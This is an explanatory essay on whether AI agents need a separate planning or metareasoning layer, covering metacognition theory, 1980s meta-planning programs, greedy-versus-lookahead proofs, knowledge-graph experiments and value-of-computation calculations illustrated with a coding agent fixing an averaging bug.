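# Planning as a layer above reasoning in AI systems: the case for it, the decisions it makes and how it fails

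## What does it mean for a model to plan its own thinking?

A planning layer is the part of an AI system that decides how the system reasons: which approach to take to a task, how much effort to spend, what to check and when to stop. Some researchers think that systems built on language models need a separate component for these decisions. Others train the model itself to make them. The idea and some of the disagreements about it are older than language models, but people debating it now take for granted a few facts about how these systems work.

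A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. It can answer a question straight away or write out intermediate steps first. Reasoning here means the steps by which a model works from a task towards an answer or a next action. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train models to write such chains, describes a chain as a series of nodes leading from question to answer, each holding a piece of working and its result.

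A model can't open a file or run a test on its own. It can only produce text, such as a command for another program to run. An agent is a system in which a model acts on an environment over several steps, observing the result of each action before reasoning about the next. The program that makes this possible is the harness, which Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, describe as the runtime that coordinates model calls and manages the run. The harness sends the model a task, runs any command the model returns, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again. It also stores the agent's memory.

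### One bug, and three things to think about

Suppose a user reports that a function for averaging a column of numbers returns too low a figure whenever some entries are missing, and asks a coding agent to fix it.

Part of the agent's work is ordinary reasoning about the bug in the code. The function adds up the numbers that are present but divides by the length of the whole column, so every missing entry counts as a zero. It should divide by the number of entries present.

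The agent also needs an action plan, an ordered set of steps to take in the world. The standard plan for fixing a bug is to find the faulty code, reproduce the fault with a test that fails, patch the code, and then test the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plan to Action* that several coding harnesses include some version of this sequence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Three related terms apply to action plans and to other plans. Plan compliance is how far an agent's actual steps match the plan it received or wrote. Replanning is revising or replacing the plan after new observations. If the agent keeps notes on how it fixes bugs and rewrites them from its own experience, the notes are a self-modifying strategy.

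A thinking plan, by contrast, is a set of decisions about how to reason, none of which changes a file. The agent decides whether the bug is hard or one careful reading will do, whether to read the function from the top or work backwards from the wrong average, how many attempts to make before giving up on an approach, and what would show that the fix is wrong. For this bug, one good test is a column with no entries, where the corrected function would divide by zero.

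One way to tell the two plans apart is to ask whether they would still work for another model. The action plan mostly would, but the thinking plan might not, because a bug that is hard for one model may be easy for another, and the sensible number of attempts depends on which model is trying. The distinction is harder to see in testing. "Run the tests" is a step in the action plan, while "one passing test isn't enough here, because the diagnosis was a guess" is a judgement about the agent's own reasoning, but both lead to the same command.

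People use "planning" to mean both laying out an agent's actions and deciding how hard it should think, which causes some confusion. Liu and colleagues found that agents resolved more issues when the prompt contained the standard four-stage plan. This is evidence about action plans, but it doesn't show whether an agent gains anything by first deciding how hard to think.

### Object level and meta level

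The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split mental processes into an object level, which does the task itself, and a meta level, which oversees that work. They took these terms from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap. The meta level receives information about the work through monitoring, and can start, continue or end actions at the object level through control.

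In the bug example, "the divisor is wrong" is at the object level, "the last two patches failed the same test" is monitoring, and "stop patching and go back to the diagnosis" is control.

The meta level holds a model of the object level and updates it as reports come in, while the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens list some arrangements that don't qualify, and these are useful for judging AI systems. One is control without feedback, such as a prompt that tells an agent to "think carefully and make three attempts", whatever happens. Another is a spy, which sees everything but can't change any of it, much like a program that logs an agent's mistakes for someone to read later. A third is a symmetrical pair, for which their example is two department chairmen discussing their departments. Two models that comment on each other's patches seem to be such a pair, with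 neither at a meta level to the other.

The theory also covers planning ahead. A student preparing for an exam decides how well they need to know each item, judges in advance which items will be hard, chooses a way of studying and divides up the time. A model's thinking plan for a bug report would contain similar decisions.

In the same chapter, Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which college students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it. They recalled 49% of the items on the test. The students were using their meta level to decide when to stop, and they stopped much too early. Nelson and Narens accordingly treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, who still act on those measurements. An AI system with a planning layer is exposed to the same problem. If it estimates its own progress badly, more power to act on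 that estimate may not help.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to machines. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, translated the theory into algorithms for language models, but say they offer no experiment to validate the result. A theory of human memory can't establish that a system needs particular parts, although it supplies good names for them.

### Programs that planned their planning

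Computer scientists had met the problem a decade before Nelson and Narens wrote. Many AI programs of the 1970s kept an agenda, a queue of tasks waiting to run, and needed a way to choose the next one. Giving each task a priority is difficult because the priority depends on which other tasks are waiting. The number of pairs of tasks grows with the square of the number of tasks, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially, so the rules for choosing a task become harder to manage than the problem they were meant to help solve.

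Stefik (1981), in *Planning and Meta-Planning*, described this as two problems mixed together. He illustrates them with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat without anyone being eaten. Taking certain passengers across is a move in the puzzle. Deciding to list some plausible sequences of crossings, or to draw the puzzle differently, is a move in the process of solving it. Moves in the puzzle are meant to get everybody across, while moves in the solving process are meant to find a solution before time or memory runs out.

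His program, MOLGEN, designed gene-cloning experiments and kept these matters in separate layers. The bottom layer, laboratory space, described genes, enzymes and what a technician can do with them. Above it, design space held the operations for building an experimental plan, such as proposing a step or making a vague step specific. At the top, strategy space chose which design operation to run next. Stefik said that design space plans and strategy space "meta-plans". MOLGEN's cautious strategy was to make every decision that the known constraints settled, suspend the others until more information arrived, guess only when nothing else was left to do, and undo any guess that led to a contradiction. In the terms used here, design space produced an action plan for the laboratory, and strategy space made the thinking plan for producing it.

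Stefik didn't systematically measure whether the strategy layer helped, but a programming error provided some evidence. An early version applied its priorities backwards, so the least urgent design operations ran first. The program still seemed to reach correct decisions, but it kept starting tasks, suspending them for lack of information and resuming them, and it never completed a plan. The order of operations therefore had a considerable effect on how much work the program did, and apparently less effect on the quality of each decision. This is a single anecdote, and it compares a sensible order with a reversed one, so it doesn't show how a program without a strategy layer would have performed.

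Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, used the same word for a different design. His example is a person who wants nails and also wants a hammer. Each goal has an easy plan, which is to go to the hardware store, buy the item and come home. An intelligent planner would notice that it is silly to make two trips. Wilensky proposed treating such difficulties as goals themselves, or "meta-goals", and giving them to the same planner that handles ordinary goals. When two goals conflict, for example, the planner acquires the goal of resolving the conflict. Four general principles generate these meta-goals: don't waste resources, achieve as many goals as possible, maximise the value of the goals achieved, and avoid impossible goals. PANDORA, the system meant to implement this design, was still being built, so the paper presents an architecture and an argument but no results.

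Stefik thus gave planning about planning its own layer, with its own operations, while Wilensky argued that one general planner could handle both levels. Neither claimed to have invented reasoning about control. Stefik credits a 1963 suggestion by Herbert Simon and Randall Davis's "meta-rules", which reordered and pruned the rules that a medical diagnosis program would consider. Davis also thought about rules to govern the meta-rules but found no examples in medicine. Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, still counted the difficulty of specifying control among the biggest problems in AI programming.

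A language model can be given advice about how to think as an ordinary sentence. Before language models, Stefik had noticed that books on problem solving are full of good advice, such as to examine your guess before you grow attached to it, but that a program usually had no place to put it. He had to build operations by hand to capture some of it. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) draws on Nelson and Narens to argue that reasoning models lack a dedicated meta level and should have a second model to supply one.

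### Where a planning layer can sit

The easiest place to put a thinking plan is in the text. A developer can write the plan into the prompt, or the prompt can ask the model to say first how hard the bug is and how it means to proceed. Chen and colleagues note that chains of thought can contain planning nodes of this kind, whose results constrain the steps that follow. On a long task, that constraint may be weak. Liu and colleagues point out that a plan in a prompt is only advisory. At every step the model works from whatever is in its context, and the plan may count for less and less as error messages and file contents pile up. They were studying action plans, but a thinking plan in the prompt is no easier to enforce.

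A planning layer can instead be a separate controller in the harness. Dahal and colleagues, at Meta, built one. Workers do the task itself, and a controller decides what work to assign. In each cycle the controller updates a short account of what the run has established, proposes things to do next, weighs them against the remaining budget and dispatches the chosen one, together with whichever earlier results the worker should see. For the averaging bug it might send one worker to patch the function and then give a second worker only the patch, with instructions to break it. Workers never see the controller's own deliberations. All of this costs model calls, which come out of the same budget as the workers' calls, so the controller has to save or gain more than it spends. (The expected improvement in a decision from one more piece of thinking, minus the cost of that thinking, is the value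 of computation.)

Dahal and colleagues also say that such a layer controls the chain of thought inside a single model call, whereas in an agent it controls the work already produced, deciding which patches to trust, which to build on and which to throw away. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a trained controller for the single-call case that steers other reasoning models without modifying them, including models that were not used in its training.

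The remaining place for planning is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chen and colleagues treat planning as one of several abilities that developers instil by training on worked chains of thought. Oh and Gobet describe one such method, by De Sabbata and colleagues, which rewards a chain for making the correct answer more likely and penalises it for length. The resulting models write short chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems, without a component labelled "planner" or a written plan. However, a trained habit is hard to inspect or change. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the prompt, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied.

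These arrangements can coexist. An agent might have a trained habit of testing its patches, an instruction in its prompt to reproduce the bug first, and a controller that stops it after the fourth attempt. That makes it difficult to tell which of them produced a good result.

### Three claims

The case for a planning layer usually runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The weakest claim is that planning one's thinking is useful: a system does better, or does as well with less computation, when some part of it decides which approach to take, how much effort to make, what to check and when to stop. This claim is compatible with any of the arrangements above. A model that has simply learned to use less computation on easy bugs would support it.

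A stronger claim is that the planning must be a separate layer. Dahal and colleagues argue for this when they say that control decisions deserve their own reasoning process, and so do Dong and colleagues with their second model. A test of this claim must compare a system that has a separate controller with one that makes decisions about approach and stopping in the course of its ordinary work. If the system with a controller only beats one that makes no such decisions, the result supports the usefulness of planning but doesn't show that planning must be separate.

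The last claim is that planning must come before reasoning. Oh and Gobet come closest to making it. They object that systems which generate an answer and then verify it have no stage beforehand for judging difficulty and choosing a strategy. They cite work by Luo and colleagues in which models that started down a poor path seldom recovered and lost roughly 20% in accuracy. Planning first may not prevent this, because a model that would have started with the wrong approach may well write that approach into its plan. A separate controller doesn't have to act early either. Most of the decisions in Dahal and colleagues' design come after some work has already returned. In the averaging bug example, the agent may have no sound basis for calling the problem easy or hard until it has read the function.

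## Does acting well over many steps require more than step-by-step reasoning?

Planning before reasoning would be necessary if a system that skipped it could only react to whatever came next. *MCIv3 Rev4*, by the pseudonymous blogger ultraRealist (2026), makes the bluntest version of this claim, but some researchers have argued for more careful versions.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores how bad each predicted state is, an actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores the states and their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, sets up the others for each task. For example, it might prime perception to pick out fruit in a forest, or set a subgoal by changing what the cost module measures.

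This agent can act in two ways. In Mode 1, a policy module turns the perceived state directly into an action. In Mode 2, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model simulates it, the cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total. The agent then carries out the first action or two and repeats the process. Mode 2 is demanding because the agent has only one world model, which can serve only one task at a time. LeCun therefore suggests training the policy module to imitate the results of Mode 2, so that the agent can later perform the same skill without planning.

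Planning (Mode 2) differs from reacting (Mode 1) in LeCun's design because it simulates the consequences of actions. The configurator doesn't separate the two, since it sets up the policy module for Mode 1 as well. LeCun proposed a configurator because one adjustable world model takes less hardware than many and lets tasks share knowledge. He left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published a few months before the paper, also lists building and training the configurator among the unsolved problems. The proposal describes a planning layer but gives no evidence that an agent needs one.

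Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that wise people have rules of thumb and stories for handling hard problems, and also ways of managing those strategies. In one of their examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, could trust her own judgement or trust whoever knows more, and she consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. On their account, people use metacognition to look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the outcome makes sense. They think AI systems are particularly bad at this. They find that unsurprising in language models, which predict the next token without explicitly planning ahead, although they accept that models do some planning, such as choosing rhymes for a poem.

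This argument is about thinking plans, but some of the planning can come later, because an agent can check an outcome only after doing some reasoning. The argument also doesn't require a separate layer. Johnson and colleagues suggest a controller as one possible design, along with confidence checks during the work and models that describe their own reasoning. They report no experiment comparing these designs.

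### A proof that greedy choices can fail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, try to prove that step-by-step reasoning is insufficient. They model an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each action leads to exactly one next state and earns some reward, and the agent wants the largest total. Reasoning, in this model, means giving each available action a score for how good it looks now and taking the action with the highest score. If $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, the agent follows the rule

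$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s,a)$$

Wang and colleagues call this rule greedy. They don't assume that the score contains any information about later rewards.

Suppose the coding agent with the averaging bug can start either by adding a special case that corrects the one column in the bug report or by writing a test that reproduces the fault. The special case looks more like progress, so it gets a higher score.

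| First step | Score | Reward now | Reward at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a special case | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the patch fails on other columns) | 0 |
| Write a failing test | 0.4 | 0 | 10 (the agent finds and fixes the divisor) | 10 |

The greedy agent adds the special case and ends with no reward. The score doesn't depend on the reward of 10, so the agent would make the same choice if the reward were a million. This is an instance of Wang and colleagues' Proposition 3.1: whenever a greedy agent prefers one action to another, there is some environment in which it loses an arbitrarily large amount of reward by acting on that preference.

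One remedy is beam search, which keeps several options open by retaining a fixed number of partial sequences, those with the highest total scores so far. However, Proposition 3.2 shows that no fixed number is always enough. If the beam holds two sequences and another patch also scores 0.9, the two patches fill the beam and the failing test drops out before the agent learns its value.

Proposition 3.3 is about looking ahead. An agent that simulates one step beyond each option finds a reward of 0 after the special case and 10 after the test, so it writes the test. "One step" has to mean one step past the action being considered. The paper's appendix instead defines a lookahead of one as counting only the immediate reward, which is 0 for both options, so under that definition the agent would fail.

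The same kind of construction also works against planners. The appendix considers an agent that counts the next $k$ rewards in a task of $H$ steps, where the rewards that matter always lie just out of view. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a single step, the agent can fall short of the best total by at least

$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor\frac{H-1}{k+1}\right\rfloor$$

In a task of 13 steps, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss four of the largest rewards, and one that looks three steps ahead can still miss three. A worst-case argument therefore can't show that planning is safe and reasoning isn't, unless the planner can see nearly to the end of the task.

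### Tests on knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities. To find the currency used where an author was born, an agent can follow links from the author to a birthplace, then to a country, then to its currency. Wang and colleagues used questions like this to test whether agents make the mistake that the proofs describe. They gave each agent a small graph that contained a route to the answer, so that a failure would reflect the agent's choices. Their default model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that was already old when the paper appeared.

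The paper compares the greedy rule with a beam search that keeps eight sequences, a two-step lookahead and its own planner, FLARE (Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation). Before each real step, FLARE simulates 16 routes of up to three steps. At each point, the language model proposes at most eight actions, and FLARE uses a formula to choose which one to simulate next. The formula favours actions that have led to good routes but adds a bonus for those rarely tried. The model then rates whole routes by comparing them, and FLARE credits each rating to every action along the route. Of the possible next actions, FLARE takes the one with the best average rating, then plans again from the new state.

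Wang and colleagues also marked a first step as a "myopic trap" if it had one of the highest local scores but led somewhere from which the answer was unreachable or much further away, even though a better first step was available. In the table of their results, the figures for traps and recovery are averages over three sets of questions. The accuracy figures are for the CWQ set, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks.

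| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Recovered after its first error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy rule did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to beam search adding up the same misleading scores. FLARE's advantage doesn't come just from a bigger model or more computation. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much stronger GPT-4o with the greedy rule in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE also kept improving as the token budget grew, whereas beam search and lookahead soon levelled off.

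Wang and colleagues then intervened on the first step. When they forced every agent to start correctly, the strategies performed equally well, and when they forced every agent into a trap, all of them failed. The failures follow almost automatically from how they defined a trap. CWQ questions typically need two to four links, so a correct first step completes a good part of the task, and I would give the equal performance more weight if the routes were longer. It still suggests that the greedy rule worked well enough for the rest of the route and that most of the poor performance came from the first step.

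### Does the result apply to a chain of thought?

The proofs depend on choosing the environment after seeing the score. If the score were a good estimate of the total reward to come, the failing test would score higher than the special case, and the greedy agent would write the test. The propositions show that an agent can go badly wrong by following a score that leaves out future reward. Whether a language model's preferences leave it out is an empirical question. The trap figures don't answer it, because Wang and colleagues identified traps using the same local scores that the greedy agent follows, so a high trap rate for that agent is partly a result of the method.

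The lookahead agent in Proposition 3.3 also has better information, because it knows exactly where each action leads and what reward follows. If it had to judge the second step by local scores too, and the second steps looked equally good, it would still prefer the special case. FLARE's task is harder because the language model must rate the routes itself, but its simulated moves still follow the true graph. A coding agent often can't tell what a patch will do until it runs the tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments leave out uncertain outcomes and hidden information, and that a usable evaluation may be noisy, costly or unavailable.

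The biggest problem is the definition of reasoning. A language model produces its text one token at a time, but it can still consider the consequences of an action before choosing it. For example, before changing any file, the model can write that a special case would leave the other columns wrong, and that sentence then influences its choice of action. This written lookahead may be inaccurate, but the greedy rule in the experiments excludes it by construction. The four models in the knowledge-graph tests also predate most of the training that teaches models to write long chains of thought.

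The paper's results on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks through text commands, suggest that planning ahead helps. ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded on 61.3% of tasks. Adding a tree search that committed to a whole plan raised this to 73.5%, and adding FLARE, which replans after every action, raised it to 77.8%. But a policy labelled "Think", trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful behaviour), reached 77.4% without an external search. On a test of 200 tasks, that is less than one task below FLARE. Wang and colleagues think the trained policy partly looks ahead, which seems reasonable, but if so, the lookahead doesn't have to happen outside the model.

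*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* found a similar pattern when testing whether language models can write complete plans. Chain-of-thought prompting mainly made individual steps executable and did little to make whole plans valid, while reinforcement learning improved both, especially on longer problems. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that local coherence isn't enough, although the improvement in whole plans again came from training.

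Their argument still gives a good reason to judge early actions by where they lead, particularly when the agent can't undo them. Widening the search is a poor substitute for looking ahead if the same short-sighted score ranks the options. All of this concerns action plans, though. FLARE uses the same number of simulations and the same depth for easy and hard questions. Its formula for choosing which route to simulate next is a small piece of meta-level control, but it has no step for deciding whether a question needs a search at all.

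The remaining failures support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues read 50 failed runs for each method and dataset. With FLARE, fewer failures came from a short-sighted early choice, and a larger share came from looping or stopping before reaching the answer. Even with better action planning, the agent had trouble monitoring its progress and deciding when to stop, which a thinking plan should handle.

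### Competent action without a controlling plan

Decades earlier, some researchers had rejected the choice between planning and mere reaction. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that robots could do without a central planner or a detailed internal model because they could keep checking the world itself. He built them from layers that linked sensors to motors fairly directly. One robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices, though no part of it held a plan for fetching one. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers. Because the robot's situation determined the order of its actions, Herbert could also grasp a can that someone put straight into its hand.

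Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case with a video game in *Pengi* (1987). The player controls a penguin that kicks blocks of ice at bees. Their program stored no sequence of moves. It repeatedly looked for things relevant to what it was doing, such as the bee chasing it or a block it could kick, and chose an action accordingly. It could get behind a block and kick it at a bee without having planned to several moves earlier.

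Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied how people use plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she gives the example of a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and decides on a route through them. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with practised skills, and the plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use them. She also filmed people using a photocopier whose help system matched their actions to a stored plan. If users misunderstood an instruction but still did something that fitted the plan, the machine continued without detecting the misunderstanding.

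Agre and Chapman's *What Are Plans For?* (1990) distinguishes plans that work like programs, which a simple mechanism executes, from plans that work like directions from another person, which the user has to interpret while following them. Someone told to "take the first right", for example, has to decide whether an alley counts. Plans for how to think also need interpreting. An agent told to abandon an approach after three attempts has to decide whether a slightly different patch is a new approach, and a further plan for making that decision would also need interpreting.

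Critics raised good objections to this work. David Kirsh, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), accepted that Brooks's methods could go a long way but argued that many human activities depend on things that can't be sensed, such as future events and other people's intentions. Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that an agent with a ready response to every situation would need a table that grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that his programs had no such table, and described a program that solved a block-stacking problem of Ginsberg's by attending to a few relevant blocks at a time. Brooks also did a lot of planning himself when he decided which layers a robot should have. Similarly, the quick reactions of LeCun's Mode 1 can be copies of plans that Mode 2 worked out earlier.

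Neither side's examples cover every kind of task. Herbert could rely on its sensors because when it failed to grasp a can, it could try again. An agent that follows a wrong first link in a knowledge graph may get no sign of the mistake, and the greedy agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments seldom recovered from one. Fixing the averaging bug is more like Herbert's task, because a failed test gives quick feedback and the agent can undo the patch. Before overwriting the only copy of the data, though, the agent would need to think about the consequences.

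## When is thinking about how to think worth its cost?

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how much thinking a decision deserves. It treats each piece of thinking as an action with a cost. The theory began as a correction to the standard account of rational choice, in which a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). That account assumes the person has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 objection that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the work cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking without paradox. In 1971 another statistician, I. J. Good, gave the name "type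 II rationality" to maximising expected utility with the cost of thinking included. Type I rationality ignores that cost.

### The value of one more check

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this ideal into a theory for computer programs in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. Say that an agent has beliefs $b$, that $U(a)$ is the utility of action $a$, and that a computation $c$ would change the agent's beliefs to $b'$. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value as

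$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

In words, the value of a computation is the expected utility of the best choice after the computation, minus that of the best choice now, minus the computation's cost. The agent can't know beforehand what it will learn, so it averages over the possibilities. It performs the computation with the highest value, and when no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

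Suppose the coding agent has two possible diagnoses for the averaging bug: (A) the function divides by the wrong number, or (B) the code that loads the column turns missing entries into zeros. The agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and it scores 1 for choosing the right diagnosis and 0 for the wrong one. Tracing through the loading code would point to the right diagnosis 80% of the time, whichever it is, but would take 0.05 off the agent's score.

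Without the check, the agent picks A and is right with probability 0.6. If the check points to A, the probability of A rises to about 0.86. If it points to B, the probability of B rises to about 0.73. Either way, the agent does best to follow the check, which makes it right with probability 0.8. The check is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Now suppose A starts at 0.9. Even if the check points to B, the probability of A falls only to about 0.69, and the agent still picks A. The check cannot change the choice, so its net value is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.05. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile whenever the leading diagnosis has a probability below 0.75.

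If the check were free, it couldn't make an ideal reasoner worse off on average. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this as lore about rational belief: a rational agent should never turn down free information, and any apparent exception should prompt a search for a reason the information isn't really free. However, the guarantee holds only for an agent that weighs the evidence properly. An agent that always obeyed the check would go from 90% right to 80% right in the case where A starts at 0.9. Language models may have a similar problem, since De Sabbata and colleagues cite evidence that unnecessary reasoning can lower the models' accuracy.

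### Paying to decide whether to check

An agent that knows its own probabilities can apply the 0.75 rule with almost no effort. A language model may need extra effort to work out how sure it should be. Suppose half of its tasks are uncertain, with A starting at 0.6, and half are near-certain, with A starting at 0.9. The table shows each policy's payoff relative to never checking, before subtracting anything for the effort of deciding.

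| Policy | Uncertain task | Near-certain task | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Check only uncertain tasks | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |

Choosing perfectly when to check gains 0.025 more per task than always checking. Making that choice is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.025, which is half the cost of a check. If it costs more, the agent should always check.

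The selection also has to be accurate. If the agent sorts each kind of task correctly with probability $q$, it gains $0.1q-0.025$ per task on average, before subtracting the cost of the decision. Even if that cost is zero, selecting is better than always checking only when $q$ is above 0.75. At 90% accuracy, the decision has to cost less than 0.015 to be worthwhile. As with the students who stopped studying too early, poor monitoring can cancel the whole gain from better control.

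The benefit of perfect selection also depends on the mix of tasks. It adds little over checking everything when nearly all tasks are uncertain, or over checking nothing when nearly all are near-certain. It adds the most when a quarter of the tasks are uncertain, and even then only 0.0375. Selection helps more when an agent handles its own checks badly. If the agent always follows the check's result, checking everything gains 0.15 on uncertain tasks and loses 0.15 on near-certain ones, so perfect selection adds the full 0.075.

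A planning layer is easiest to justify when tasks vary a lot, when needless thinking takes a lot of time or compute or does harm, and when the system can tell its tasks apart with little computation. Testing the layer only on hard problems could make it look useless, and comparing it with a badly chosen fixed rule could make it look better than it is.

### Who plans the planning?

If thinking needs planning, then planning should need planning too, because it is a kind of thinking. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised this objection in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule or a plan. A person can consult a plan intelligently or stupidly, and if doing it intelligently required a further plan, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that some intelligent performances are not planned beforehand.

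Economists ran into this problem when they tried to explain imperfect choices as the best available given the effort that thinking takes. Lipman asks why a person who chooses actions imperfectly, because choosing better takes effort, would choose a method of deciding perfectly. In his example, someone can take $100 or take a payment that is zero if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. They can understand this rule without knowing which payment it gives. They could try to compute the answer but may not know whether their calculator can handle the number. They could buy a book of algorithms but may not know whether it would help. Each option adds another uncertainty, which suggests further options for resolving it.

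Lipman proved that this expansion ends in a set of options that already includes every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about those same options. The ordinary infinite sequence of levels (first, second, third and so on) doesn't always converge, so the construction may have to continue beyond it. Only the economist building the model has to work through these levels. In the completed model, the agent takes the option that looks best.

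This answers the charge that the theory is incoherent, but it is of little use to a programmer. Thorstad objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) that the further such models go, the less they resemble any problem that a limited agent faces. He adds that the effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefit soon shrinks.

The bug example shows how quickly the benefit of adding layers can run out. If the agent can select tasks to check perfectly at a cost of 0.01 a task, it earns 0.065, compared with 0.075 if the selection were free. Another layer that decides when to run the selection could add at most 0.01, so it would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. The layer above it would have even less to save. An agent can therefore stop adding layers once it knows that the remaining gain is smaller than the cost of the next layer, without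 proving that its current arrangement is the best one.

The top level can also be a habit or a fixed rule, such as "Check whenever the leading diagnosis is below 0.75", which the agent follows without deliberating. Somebody has to work out the rule, but only once, so the effort is spread over every later task. Rules like this can also come from experience. Oh and Gobet describe a model of human strategy choice, by Lieder and Griffiths, in which a person learns to predict which way of thinking suits each type of problem. A rule fits only the kinds of task that produced it, and a check that was 80% reliable on last year's bugs may not be on this year's.

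No rule of this sort will prevent every mistake. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. To never trust a bad shortcut, a mind would have to override all its shortcuts, including the many that work. One careless answer is therefore weak evidence of a bad policy. The same is true when an agent skips a check and turns out to be wrong, so its policy should be judged over many tasks.

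A third way to keep the problem small is to look only one computation ahead. According to the CogSci Summaries notes on their paper, Russell and Wefald estimated the value of a step of thinking by assuming that the agent would act immediately after it. The formula above rests on the same assumption. The full value is harder to calculate. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the improvement from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

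The shortcut can stop an agent too early. In the earlier case where A starts at 0.9, suppose that each check costs only 0.01 and that the agent can run a second, independent check. One check still can't change the choice, so its one-step value is −0.01 and the agent stops. But if two checks both point to B, the probability of B rises to 0.64 and the agent should switch. Running the second check only when the first points to B raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.928, at an average cost of about 0.013. The shortcut misses this net gain of about 0.015.

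### How people ration their planning

People have to ration their thinking too, and psychologists have used the theory to predict how they do it. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of someone packing for a flight, who needs a rough idea of how to get to the airport but can leave the route from security to the gate until later.

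In their model, a person at position $s$ decides how much attention, $\beta$, to give to each future position. The attention produces a partial plan $\tilde{\pi}^\beta$, and the person chooses $\beta$ to achieve

$$V_\lambda(s)=\max_{\beta}\Big\{\sum_a \tilde{\pi}^\beta(a\mid s)\,Q_\lambda(s,a)-\lambda\,C(\tilde{\pi}^\beta)\Big\}$$

Here $Q_\lambda(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$, taking into account the planning the person will do later. $C$ measures how detailed the plan is by how far it departs from moving at random, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that detail counts against the plan. The best partial plans are detailed about nearby positions and about doorways on the way to the goal, and vague elsewhere.

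Ho and colleagues asked 50 people to navigate 50 small mazes and measured how long each person took to make a first move. If people plan efficiently, they should take longer in mazes where the best partial plan needs more detail. They did, and the model's measure of planning effort contributed more to predicting the delays than any of seven alternatives, including the length of the shortest route. On its own, though, this measure accounted for only about 12% of the variation between mazes in the average log delay.

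In another experiment, with 60 people, each person's marker sometimes jumped to a random place in the maze. People should move again sooner if they already had a plan for the new place. Response times fitted this prediction too, but the effect became much weaker once Ho and colleagues allowed for the distance of the jump, which was itself a strong predictor. Some of the delay may just be the time it takes to find a marker that has moved a long way. A later paper, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021), argues that people also simplify their picture of the task itself.

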